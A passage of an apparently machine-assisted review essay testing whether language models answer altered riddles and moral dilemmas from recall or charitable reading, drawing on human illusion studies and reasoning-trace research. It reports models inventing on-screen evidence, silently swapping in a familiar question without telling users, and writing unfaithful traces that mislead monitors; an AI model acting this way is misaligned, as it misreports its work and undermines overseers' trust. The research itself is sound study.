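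The recall account is consistent with the improvement if newer models are better at checking a stored answer against the prompt. They may also have learned the altered versions. The version in which the surgeon is the boy's father is now well known, so a model trained on it can recall the correct answer as it once recalled the wrong one. High scores on published altered puzzles are therefore weaker evidence of careful reading than high scores on new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86.0% is stronger evidence in this respect, because the Princeton team wrote its own altered riddles and chose changes that weren't readily available online.

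## How people read altered moral scenarios

If models give the familiar answer because they are reading charitably, people who read the same altered text should often give it too. Most participants in *The Riddle Riddle* probably didn't know the original riddles, so a fairer comparison needs material that people know well. Psychologists have used Bible stories and general knowledge for this since the 1980s, and a recent study used everyday judgments of right and wrong.

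### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even if they know that Noah built the Ark. Erickson and Mattson described this in 1981, and psychologists call it the Moses illusion. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) collected the results of the first twenty years of research. Erickson and Mattson's participants gave the familiar answer 52.3% of the time, although the experiment had only four altered questions. When the researchers turned the questions into statements for people to mark true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%.

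*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarises four explanations of the illusion that Reder and Kusbit tested in 1991. One, close to the cooperative-reading defense, is that listeners notice the wrong name but overlook it to be helpful. Reder and Kusbit asked some participants to answer the gist of each question and others to take it literally and say "can't say" if it contained an error. If people normally notice the error and choose to ignore it, spotting errors should be the easier task. But participants who had to spot errors were slower and made more mistakes. They still gave the familiar answer to about a third of the altered questions.

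People seem to take in the word "Moses" even when they miss the error. When participants read the questions one word at a time, they spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. Slow recall of the right fact doesn't seem to explain the misses either, because studying the facts beforehand made participants faster and more accurate on ordinary questions but didn't help them catch errors.

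Reder and Kusbit rejected other explanations and settled on partial matching, in which a reader compares the question with memory and accepts it once enough of it fits. Readers often accept Moses in place of Noah because both are biblical figures, but they never accept Richard Nixon. This explanation treats the illusion as a lapse and closely resembles the recall account of language models.

Barton and Sanford's 1993 experiments, which Büttner also summarises, are the nearest human parallel to the trolley problem with five dead people. They described an accident and asked people where to bury the survivors. In one experiment, only 60% noticed that survivors are alive and shouldn't be buried. When the question used "the injured" instead, which only implies that they are alive, 17.5% noticed.

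The type of accident also mattered. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% of people noticed the problem after a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% after a bicycle crash, presumably because people expect a plane crash to lead to burials. The trolley problem is about deaths too, so people might easily overlook the word "dead" in an altered version, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Lapse or repair?

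Reder and Kusbit's experiment is evidence against deliberate courtesy, but not against noisy-channel inference, which people make without noticing. Someone who asks about Moses and the Ark almost certainly means Noah, because the two names are easy to confuse and the literal question has no answer. A reader who corrected the name automatically would also find it easier to answer the gist of the question than to spot the error. That reader wouldn't change Nixon to Noah, because hardly anyone would confuse those names. Both findings therefore fit automatic correction as well as they fit partial matching.

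In at least one well-known illusion, readers may be repairing the sentence rather than misreading it. People usually take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that nobody should ignore a head injury, although it literally means the opposite. Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson proposed in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions* (2023) that readers infer a more sensible message from the words on the page.

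Other evidence about the Moses illusion is harder to explain as repair. In the literal task, participants knew that some questions contained errors and that the experimenter wanted them to say so. Readers who were working out the speaker's intent should therefore have stopped correcting the questions. In a later experiment by Kamas and colleagues, some participants only pressed a button to mark each question as normal or distorted. According to Büttner, they caught 62% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% for people who also had to answer. So people miss many errors even when they don't have to answer the question or help the person asking it.

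Print quality also matters, though apparently in the opposite direction from what the repair explanation predicts. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* describes two experiments in which a hard-to-read font made people more likely to notice the error. If readers treat text as a noisy channel, they should be readier to doubt a word in poor print, and so to correct it without comment. A defender of the repair explanation could answer that an ugly font is little evidence of what the writer meant. But participants also got fewer ordinary questions right in the difficult font, so they seem to have become more wary of whatever answer came to mind first.

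Hsu and Kaiser's *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions* found that a typo or a missing word can make readers less likely to catch the wrong name. Distraction is the obvious explanation, but a writer who makes one mistake has probably made others, which would justify more repairs. The effect therefore doesn't settle whether readers overlook the wrong name or charitably correct it.

Readers who miss the change may still register it. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that people who gave the wrong answer were less confident, even when they had little opportunity to think. Charitable reading requires the altered word to have some such influence, but confidence could also fall if the altered word was only just close enough to the original to pass as a match.

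In *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, Paape (2024) proposes that both processes compete within the same reader, who sometimes consciously infers an error and sometimes just reads superficially. Paape's examples are implausible sentences such as the one about the mother, the candle and the daughter. If the same holds for the Moses question, we can't tell from a person's familiar answer which process produced it.

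The Moses illusion therefore only weakly supports the cooperative-reading defense. If people miss the wrong name, they and the models are making similar mistakes, and neither is being charitable. If people notice the name and silently correct it, the illusion supports charitable reading of changes that are easy to make by accident and that leave the literal question unanswerable. The word "dead" in the trolley problem is unlikely to be a slip, and the question can still be answered as written.

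### Thirty moral scenarios with a few words changed

Some psychologists have suggested using language models in place of human participants. One reason was a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the agreement depended on wording that was common in the training data. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. For example, they changed a scenario in which a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" so that the person does it "to shave him".

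The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw either the original or the reworded scenarios and rated every action from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur, which other researchers had made by training that Llama model on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

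People and models received the same instructions, which warned that some scenarios would contain surprising words or bizarre behavior. The instructions stated that "these are not errors" and told raters to assume that the events had happened as described. Raters therefore did not have the usual reason to correct a scenario, which is that an odd detail may be a mistake.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Correlation between the rater's own original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
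|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

All four models agreed with people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, but the agreement fell sharply on the reworded ones. People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from -2.94 to 0.48, which is close to neutral, while GPT-4o-mini's went from -3.90 to -3.82. In another original scenario, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly neighbor can get in. When the neighbor became an "elderly mosquito", people's average rating rose from -2.36 to 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini's only rose from -3.47 to -3.28.

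The result is less clear-cut for Llama and Centaur. Their ratings changed by a little over half as much as people's, and their correlations (0.80 and 0.83) weren't statistically significantly different from people's (0.54) after correction for multiple comparisons. But a separate test found that the pattern of change from the original ratings to the new ones differed between people and each of these models. Centaur's training on human responses made almost no difference.

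This is strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini in particular was not reading charitably. A charitable reader would have believed the instructions and rated the scenarios as written. The model may have been too weak to follow the instructions, but that would also be a failure of reading. The prompts also included rated examples of moral scenarios, which might have encouraged the models to treat the new scenarios as ordinary ones.

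Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, which is close to the recall account. But the scenarios aren't famous, so a model needn't have stored a rating for any of them. It may instead have learned that texts about cutting off an elder's beard tend to describe something cruel.

### Did GPT-4o-mini hold firm where the change could be a slip?

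If GPT-4o-mini ignored the instructions and corrected the scenarios anyway, it should have kept its old rating mainly where someone could easily have made the change by accident. Someone is much more likely to type "shave" for "shame" by mistake than "mosquito" for "neighbor".

| Original wording → new wording | Could it be a slip? | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to shame him" → "to shave him" | Easily | -2.94 → 0.48 | -3.90 → -3.82 |
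| "too much change" → "too little change" | Fairly easily | 2.85 → 1.32 | 3.85 → 3.78 |
| "wrongfully convicted" → "rightfully convicted" | Fairly easily | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair "cross" → "into" a busy intersection | Fairly easily | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |
| Elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" | Hardly | -2.36 → 1.22 | -3.47 → -3.28 |
| Lashed a pony with a "whip" → "blade of grass" | Hardly | -1.96 → -1.10 | -3.58 → -3.56 |
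| Stopped his wife leaving "home" and meeting "others" → "earth" and "aliens" | Hardly | -3.00 → -0.06 | -3.98 → -3.67 |
| A friend has money trouble after a partner's death → after paying "hush money" | Hardly | 3.26 → 1.14 | 3.86 → 3.85 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed by no more than about a third of a point in either half of the table. It rated campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners almost exactly as highly as campaigning to free wrongfully convicted ones. A charitable reader might have assumed that "rightfully" was a mistake for "wrongfully", but would have had no reason to assume that "a blade of grass" was a mistake for "a whip".

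GPT-4o-mini's rating changed by more than one point in only four of the 30 scenarios. The rating was much less harsh when traps for stray cats became traps for rats (-3.96 to -1.59). It was also less harsh when a morgue worker removed a pizza from a dead body instead of eating his pizza off it, when a student copied a classmate's notes instead of an answer sheet, and when someone "took" a wounded combatant's hand instead of breaking it.

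"Took" for "broke" and "rats" for "cats" are among the easier slips to make in the set, so a charitable reader would have been more inclined to keep the old rating for these items. A possible explanation is that killing rats, copying notes and taking someone's hand are common phrases with their own moral associations, whereas few texts mention elderly mosquitoes.

This comparison illustrates the point but doesn't test it. How easily someone might make each change is a matter of judgment, the eight examples are a selection, and the researchers had already said in their instructions that none of the odd words was an error. Neither people nor models could flag a repair, because they could answer only with a number.

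The human averages may also hide some participants who read the familiar version. People still rated helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection at 1.76, surprisingly favorable for pushing someone into traffic. Their ratings were much more spread out than for the original, with a standard deviation of 2.67 compared with 1.01, so some participants may have read "across" and others "into". When the detour to collect a friend changed from an hour to a second, the average barely fell, from 3.14 to 3.01. Participants may have missed the word "second", or they may have thought that giving a friend a lift is kind however short the detour. To tell which, the study would have needed to ask participants what they thought had happened.

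### Newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B are well behind current models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Newer models would probably do better on reworded scenarios, given how much scores on altered riddles have improved.

The closest recent work compares models with people on moral situations but doesn't reword them. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with 940 people on 60 situations. The ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The near-perfect correlations that Schröder and colleagues found on the original scenarios therefore don't show that models and people gave the same ratings, since a correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, not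 whether they match. Even on the original beard scenario, GPT-4o-mini's rating was almost a full point harsher than people's.

Anyone who repeats the rewording experiment will also have to allow for ratings that change even when the meaning of a dilemma doesn't. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, reworded a sample of moral dilemmas without changing their meaning. The models' most common rating was the same for all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, although the ranking of the dilemmas stayed much the same. A changed rating therefore shows that a model has taken in a changed detail only if it moves in the right direction and by more than it would after a paraphrase.

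### When only irrelevant details change

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied edits that shouldn't affect the verdict. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash then made small edits to each post, such as removing a sentence, changing the weather or adding an irrelevant remark. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

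GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault in each post. Small edits changed their verdicts 7.5% of the time, about what one would expect by chance, since their verdicts also changed on 4% to 13% of posts when the text stayed the same. This stability is desirable, but it doesn't show that the models judged the edited details to be irrelevant. A model that ignored every small edit would also score well here, but it would fail on "shave" and "mosquito". A better experiment would make two edits of the same size to each post, one that matters and one that doesn't.

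Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. When Gemini retold the posts in the third person, or as ordinary first-person accounts without the forum's jargon, 24.3% of the verdicts changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think models use the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social situation. If so, models respond to who is speaking, as charitable reading requires. But the retellings also changed far more of the wording and no longer looked like forum posts, so a model could react to them without inferring anything about the narrator. None of the edits imitated an accidental mistake, and the researchers chose recent posts partly to avoid texts the models had seen in training. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a model would correct a mistake in a famous dilemma.

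### The same kind of reasoning for every dilemma

Models may also justify their verdicts in much the same way whatever the dilemma. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about a broken promise. They used another model to sort more than 600 responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of typical human reasoning. About half of human reasoning is at stage 4, which centers on following society's rules.

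The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers because training rewards such language. A model with a standard way of discussing dilemmas might well use it even when the five people in the trolley problem are already dead, without taking that change into account.

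That is only a possibility, because the researchers didn't alter any of the dilemmas. They also go too far when they treat similar stages as identical outputs. The stage describes the type of justification, and two answers can appeal to the same principle but recommend opposite actions. A philosopher could read all six cases carefully, argue from human dignity in each, and look just as uniform. Repeating the test with altered versions of the six dilemmas would be more informative, because it would show whether a model defends saving five corpses with the same argument it uses for saving five living people.

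## What reasoning traces show about noticing the change

A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, sometimes shows whether the model registered the altered detail, which is rarely clear from the final answer alone. The cooperative-reading defense holds only if the altered words affect the model and the model treats them as the user's mistake. If a model writes that the user must have meant five living people, and then recommends pulling the lever, its trace is at least some evidence of both.

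### Four kinds of trace

When the five people on the trolley track are already dead, a trace can deal with that fact in four ways.

| What the model writes | Likely answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the five being dead | Familiar | Recall, though a silent correction would look the same |
| The five are dead, which is probably a mistake | Familiar | Cooperative reading, if this remark influenced the answer |
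| The five are dead, followed by reasoning about saving five lives | Familiar | The model registered the change, but a stored answer or habit prevailed |
| The five are dead, so pulling the lever saves nobody | Literal | The model took the text at face value |

simonw posted a transcript of Claude Sonnet 4 answering the riddle about the emphatically male surgeon. That reply belongs in the third row because the model mentioned the change but still looked for a twist.

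A model that suspects a typo may mention it only in its reasoning trace, which many users never open. Those users get an answer to the familiar dilemma without being told that the model substituted it for theirs.

### Models that suspect a typo

The most relevant evidence comes from mathematics and logic puzzles. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) created a collection called ReasoningTrap by altering 84 competition mathematics problems and 80 well-known puzzles. One puzzle is a version of Fibonacci's rabbits, which normally breed every month, but here the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never grows. Another resembles the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, but its text includes the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem".

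The team read the traces of models that got such questions wrong and named three patterns. In "Interpretation Overload", the model keeps reinterpreting the question, and may switch between readings and contradict itself. In "Partial Instruction Attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones. In "Input Distrust", it assumes the question contains a typo, translation mistake or other error, and dismisses the stated condition.

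Input Distrust is the pattern one would expect if the cooperative-reading defense were right. The model registers the condition and attributes it to a mistake by whoever wrote the question. Jang and colleagues describe the pattern as specific to models trained to reason at length, and concede that suspecting a user's mistake is "not inherently incorrect". So at least some models sometimes write what a charitable reader would think.

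The suspicion may still be unreasonable. "Infertile" is only two letters away from "fertile", but someone who meant ordinary rabbits would also have had to add "permanently" by accident, and nobody accidentally writes that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi. A model that blames a typo for either phrase may really be making an inference about the writer, but it is a bad one. The defense claims both that models make such inferences and that the inferences are sensible, and Input Distrust supports the first claim much more than the second.

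ReasoningTrap also contains changes that could more plausibly be slips. In a puzzle based on Hilbert's Hotel, a thought experiment about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, a car arrives at an infinite parking garage that is "partially full", so the attendant can direct it to an empty space. A forgetful writer might well have added "partially". In another puzzle, one of 12 coins is supposedly heavier than the rest, but a separate sentence states that all the coins are identical. A person would not add that sentence by mistake. If models were reading charitably, they would blame a typo much more often in the garage puzzle than in the coin puzzle. Counting typo remarks across all 80 puzzles would be an easy way to check.

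### Noticing the condition and still getting it wrong

A model may get an altered puzzle wrong because it overlooked the condition or because it noticed the condition and didn't act on it. Jang and colleagues tried to separate these. They had GPT-4o-mini compare the first 15 paragraphs of each response with a correct solution, and counted the condition as noticed if any part resembled any step of that solution. They then calculated a score from those runs alone:

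score = runs that noticed the condition and got the right answer ÷ runs that noticed the condition

The table shows this score for the 80 puzzles, which each model answered 16 times. All models were told to reason step by step, so even a model with thinking turned off wrote out some reasoning. The last two rows compare two related models, one of which was trained to reason at length.

| Model | Noticed, without → with thinking | Right when noticed | Right overall |
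|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 96% | 74% → 38% | 68% → 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 97% | 74% → 38% | 65% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% → 80% | 80% → 66% | 73% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 94% | 70% → 69% | 66% → 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80% → 97% | 66% → 52% | 54% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 73% → 98% | 41% → 39% | 30% → 38% |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B noticed the condition more often but answered correctly far less often. It noticed the condition but still answered wrongly in about 59% of runs, compared with 22% with thinking off. These failures don't fit the simplest form of the recall account, in which the model never takes in the change. The score doesn't show whether the model judged the condition to be a mistake or merely lost track of it.

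The measure of noticing is also lenient. In the garage puzzle, the first step of the correct solution is that the garage is only partially full, so a model could pass just by restating the question, which long traces often do at the start. The 96% for Qwen3-32B may therefore include many runs in which the model repeated the condition without using it. Those traces would still fall just outside the first row of the earlier table.

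Thinking didn't hurt every model. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and QwQ-32B got more puzzles right overall than the model it was built on. The two Qwen3 models were each compared with themselves, with and without thinking, so a difference in knowledge can't explain their large drop.

### Longer thinking can lead back to the familiar version

On the altered problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the researchers also interrupted Qwen3-32B's thinking and made it answer at once. Among runs that noticed the condition, it got 54% right when stopped after 2,000 tokens, 44% after 6,000, 40% after 10,000, and 33% when allowed to finish. The model needed the time on the original AIME problems, where stopping it after 2,000 tokens cut its score from 75% to 31%.

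The traces suggest why. In wrong solutions, reasoning that belonged to the familiar problem took up a growing share of the trace as it went on. Accuracy suffered little when that share was modest, but fell sharply once it exceeded about 40%.

When a trace drifts gradually back into the familiar solution, the model seems more likely to be following a well-practised method than reading charitably. A longer trace could give a charitable reader more time to become suspicious, just as a person who solves a competition problem in one line might wonder whether they had misread it. But that person would normally decide what the writer meant and then solve that problem.

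Malek and colleagues reported that thinking had the opposite effect on their simplified puzzles, where models that reason at length generally did better than the others. But most of their comparisons were between models that also differed in many other ways. In the most closely matched comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the altered puzzles than its thinking version, which agrees with the results for Qwen3.

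Other evidence on whether reasoning helps is also mixed. *When Thinking Fails* tested how well more than 20 models followed instructions, such as simple rules that a program can check, and found that step-by-step reasoning often made them worse. Reasoning helped with formatting and exact wording, but sometimes caused models to neglect simple constraints or add unnecessary content. But in ReasoningTrap, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on altered problems from MATH500, another competition set, rose from 39% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 53% at the highest.

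Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and the homemade test from May 2026 suggests that extended reasoning is much less of a liability now. The older traces are still useful for judging the charitable-reading defense, because they show what models wrote when they got altered problems wrong.

### Reaching the right answer and rejecting it

Models also reason their way from correct answers to wrong ones when there is no speaker to read charitably. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave models visual puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots, to be solved by clicking and dragging. The team then examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, three recent open-weight models whose full traces were available.

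In 68% of these attempts, the decisive wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned that belief in 89% of the attempts but gave it up by the end in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, a model worked out all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its first belief. One model calculated where a falling block would land, stated the answer, and then submitted the square it had originally picked.

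The models often defended the wrong belief with invented evidence. In 31 of the 36 attempts, they reported details that weren't on the screen, and in 32 they relied on supposed experience of how such puzzles usually work. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the attempts, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of its classifications in a sample of 50.

Visual puzzles differ from altered dilemmas, and Ding and colleagues looked only at failures, so these shares don't show how often models reject correct answers in general. But the traces offer another explanation for why a model might mention the altered detail and then return to the familiar answer. It may have formed a belief early that later reasoning failed to change. Similarly, in mathematics, *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that 89% of failures on one selected set of problems contained a stretch of reasoning that the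 model failed to escape. Cutting the trace off before that stretch and restarting improved results, which suggests that the models were often capable of a better answer.

### Telling the model that there are no typos

If a model gives the familiar answer because it treats the change as a likely mistake, telling it that there is no mistake should change the answer. Jang and colleagues came close to testing this directly by adding a statement that the problem contained no typographical errors and that the model had to follow the instructions as given. They wrote three versions, based on the three patterns they had seen in the traces, and tried each on Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on. The scores below again include only runs in which the model noticed the condition.

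| Condition | AIME problems | MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, no statement | 33% | 35% |
| Altered, version 1 | 45% | 47% |
| Altered, version 2 | 38% | 42% |
| Altered, version 3 | 41% | 38% |
| Altered, no statement, thinking off | 45% | 47% |
| Original, no statement | 75% | 88% |

Scores rose with every version of the statement ruling out a typo. This gives the defense some support, because the statement should have made no difference if the possibility of a typo had played no part in the model's answers. But scores rose by only 5 to 12 percentage points on AIME, where the gap between the altered and original problems was 42 points, and by 3 to 12 points on MATH500, where the gap was 53. Even the best version only raised the model's score to its level with thinking turned off.

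If models had made these errors mainly because they suspected typos, most of the errors should have disappeared. So many persisted that the result fits the recall account better. It is also consistent with the modest gains that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues got by telling models not to assume the standard interpretation.

Several details of the test make the result less decisive than it looks, and some of them favor the defense:

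- The researchers describe adding the statement to the model's response, not to the user's question. A reader who wants to know what a speaker meant would give more weight to an assurance from the speaker.
- There was no control statement. A sentence that merely asked for careful reading might have raised the scores just as much, in which case the gain would have nothing to do with typos.
- The samples were small. The margins of error on the AIME scores were about 7 or 8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or considerably larger than 12.
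- Not every wrong answer was the familiar one. Some of the altered problems are still hard, and a model can accept a condition and then make an ordinary mistake in algebra.

The altered mathematics problems also contain real errors, which matters when testing whether models are right to suspect errors. OpenAI models wrote and checked the problems, and two of the six printed samples have wrong answer keys. In one, the task is to find the real numbers *x* for which (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) equals 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would be marked wrong.

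The other asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/*ghi*, where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and *a* to *f* are consecutive. The answer key gives 1/36. But 1 × 5 × 6 is 6 more than 2 × 3 × 4, and the remaining numbers, 7, 8 and 9, multiply to 504, so the expression can equal 6/504, or 1/84. A third sample asks for the least value of a sum that can get arbitrarily close to a limit but never reaches it.

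Six samples are too few to show how common such faults are in the full set, but they mean that 100% isn't a realistic top score and that a model could sometimes be right to think a question is faulty. The four sample puzzles have sound answers, so the drop in the puzzle scores is better evidence that thinking itself hurt performance.

A more informative test would rerun the prompts on which the model attributed the wording to a typo, once with the user's assurance that the wording is deliberate and once with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the model usually switched to the literal answer after the assurance but not after the neutral sentence, the possibility of a typo probably influenced its original answer. If it dropped the typo remark but gave another reason for the familiar answer, the remark was probably an excuse.

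### Inference or excuse?

Even a clear statement in a reasoning trace, such as "the user probably made a typo", may not be the reason for the answer. The model could have been likely to give the familiar answer from the start, and produced the typo explanation because the altered condition conflicted with it.

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gives examples of such an excuse. Researchers asked a model to write reasoning that would lead to a particular wrong answer, as if a student had made the mistake. The model sometimes solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the required number. In one case it arrived at 18 and changed the calculation to get 36, and in another it arrived at 10 and subtracted for no reason to get 4. On the recall account, a stored answer might have a similar effect on a model that nobody had told which answer to reach.

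The order of the steps in a reasoning trace doesn't by itself show whether a model is reading charitably. Working out the literal answer and only then suggesting a typo resembles the unjustified step, but a sincere reader might do the same, since finding that a famous puzzle has become trivial is a reason to suspect a mistake in it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and models often followed it without mentioning it in their traces. The altered word in a dilemma could likewise influence a model that never mentions it. A trace that omits the word "dead" therefore doesn't prove that the model overlooked it, and a defender of the charitable reading can still claim that the model silently corrected the text. That claim is hard to refute from the trace alone, but the omission doesn't support it either.

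The same summary cites findings that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the reasoning to reach its answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model needs to work through an altered competition problem, but it can recommend pulling a lever without any reasoning. Traces on famous moral dilemmas are therefore likely to be less reliable than the mathematics traces in ReasoningTrap, which is a problem because the defense is mainly about such dilemmas.

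*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows that similar failures can come with very different traces. The researchers studied models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source text but sometimes replaced its message. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content. DeepSeek-V3 mostly stayed faithful. The researchers consider the traces with an argument more dangerous to someone monitoring the model, because the reasoning looks responsible even though the model has replaced the task with another. Explaining a changed detail as a typo can also look responsible to a reader who hasn't checked the explanation against the question.

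Researchers can test such an explanation in two fairly direct ways, one of which is to delete it from the trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted single steps from the traces of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. Most general-purpose models usually gave the same answer, so the deleted steps were largely unnecessary. For o4-mini, between 74% and 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on a set of medical questions. With an altered dilemma, researchers would delete the sentence attributing the change to a typo and let the model continue. If it still recommended saving five dead people, the sentence probably hadn't mattered, although the model might have inferred a typo again without writing it down.

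The other way is to change the factor that the trace gives as decisive. *Position* (2026) calls a trace faithful if the model's behaviour on the changed prompt matches what the trace implies. A trace that attributes the altered wording to a typo implies that the model would answer literally if there were no typo. The statement that Jang and colleagues added tests roughly this, but they averaged over all runs in which the model noticed the condition, including those where it may never have suspected a mistake. Their result therefore limits how much suspected typos can explain overall, but it doesn't show whether any particular trace was faithful.

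*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier work, concludes that the faithfulness of reasoning traces depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single figure for their reliability will settle the question for altered dilemmas. One study it reviews found that models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, but that study tested only one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer, on one set of exam questions. A remark that the prompt contains a typo deserves more weight from a reasoning model working on a difficult mathematics problem than from an ordinary chatbot answering the trolley problem. Neither remark should count as evidence of charity until someone has removed it or changed the circumstances and seen what happens.

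### Few traces on altered moral dilemmas

ReasoningTrap contains only mathematics and puzzles, and Jang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same rigidity occurs in areas where correct reasoning looks different. Published traces on altered moral dilemmas are scarce. The surgeon transcripts that simonw posted are useful examples, but they are one model's visible replies to one riddle, which isn't a moral dilemma.

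The company Lumenova AI (2025) designed a test much closer to what the question requires. It gave OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high and DeepSeek's R1 the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug for his dying wife, and several modified versions. The company expected that the models would not consistently make the most rational choice in each version. But the test measured whether each decision followed the moral logic of the scenario, which people can dispute even when they have all read the text correctly. A test of whether models notice a change should use one that nearly everyone agrees reverses the answer, such as adding the word "dead" to the trolley problem.

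Open-weight models are best suited to a proper study, because some commercial services show only a summary of the model's reasoning. Researchers could run an altered dilemma a few hundred times, have people sort the traces into the four kinds, and delete any remark that blames a typo. They should include some changes that could easily be slips and others that couldn't. In the blood-transfusion case, for instance, "the parents consent" could be a slip for "the parents don't consent", but a full sentence describing how the parents signed the consent form could not. A model that reads charitably should suspect a mistake in the short version and simply recommend the transfusion in the long one.

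## Whether models can infer a speaker's intent

The cooperative-reading defense assumes that models can work out what someone means when the words alone don't settle it, a skill linguists study in the field of pragmatics. Models do fairly well on many tests of this skill, but they miss some intentions that are plain to most people. Which intentions they miss matters more to the defense than their average score.

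### Tests of implied meaning

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared seven models with 374 people on seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor, white lies and hints. The largest models came close to people on some tasks but did worst on humor, irony and remarks that break Grice's maxims. When they answered wrongly, they tended to take the speaker literally. The study left open how they reached correct answers. They may have learned to represent something like what speakers want, or they may just rely on cues in the wording.

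*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) describes models' bias towards literal meanings as a consistent finding across tests of pragmatics. This is a problem for the claim that models are reading charitably, because a model that leans towards literal meanings should do well on altered dilemmas.

Arai and Ren's own test keeps the wording of a question fixed and changes the situation. In one item, a timid house guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host who is sitting beside an open, drafty window. The model has to choose among five meanings: telling the host to put on a jacket, complaining of cruelty, asking for the window to be closed, offering to turn on the heater, or simply wondering whether the host is cold. A timid guest in a draft most likely wants the window closed. The wrong options are meanings the question could have in other situations, so a model can't find the answer from the question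 alone.

GPT-4o wrote the situations, and Arai and Ren kept 819 items on which at least four out of five people agreed. They also picked a harder set of 400, partly because models tended to disagree with people about them. On this set, people averaged 88%, while OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models with 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65% and GPT-5 got 62%. The gap is smaller on ordinary items: GPT-4o got 62% on the hard set and 82% on the full one.

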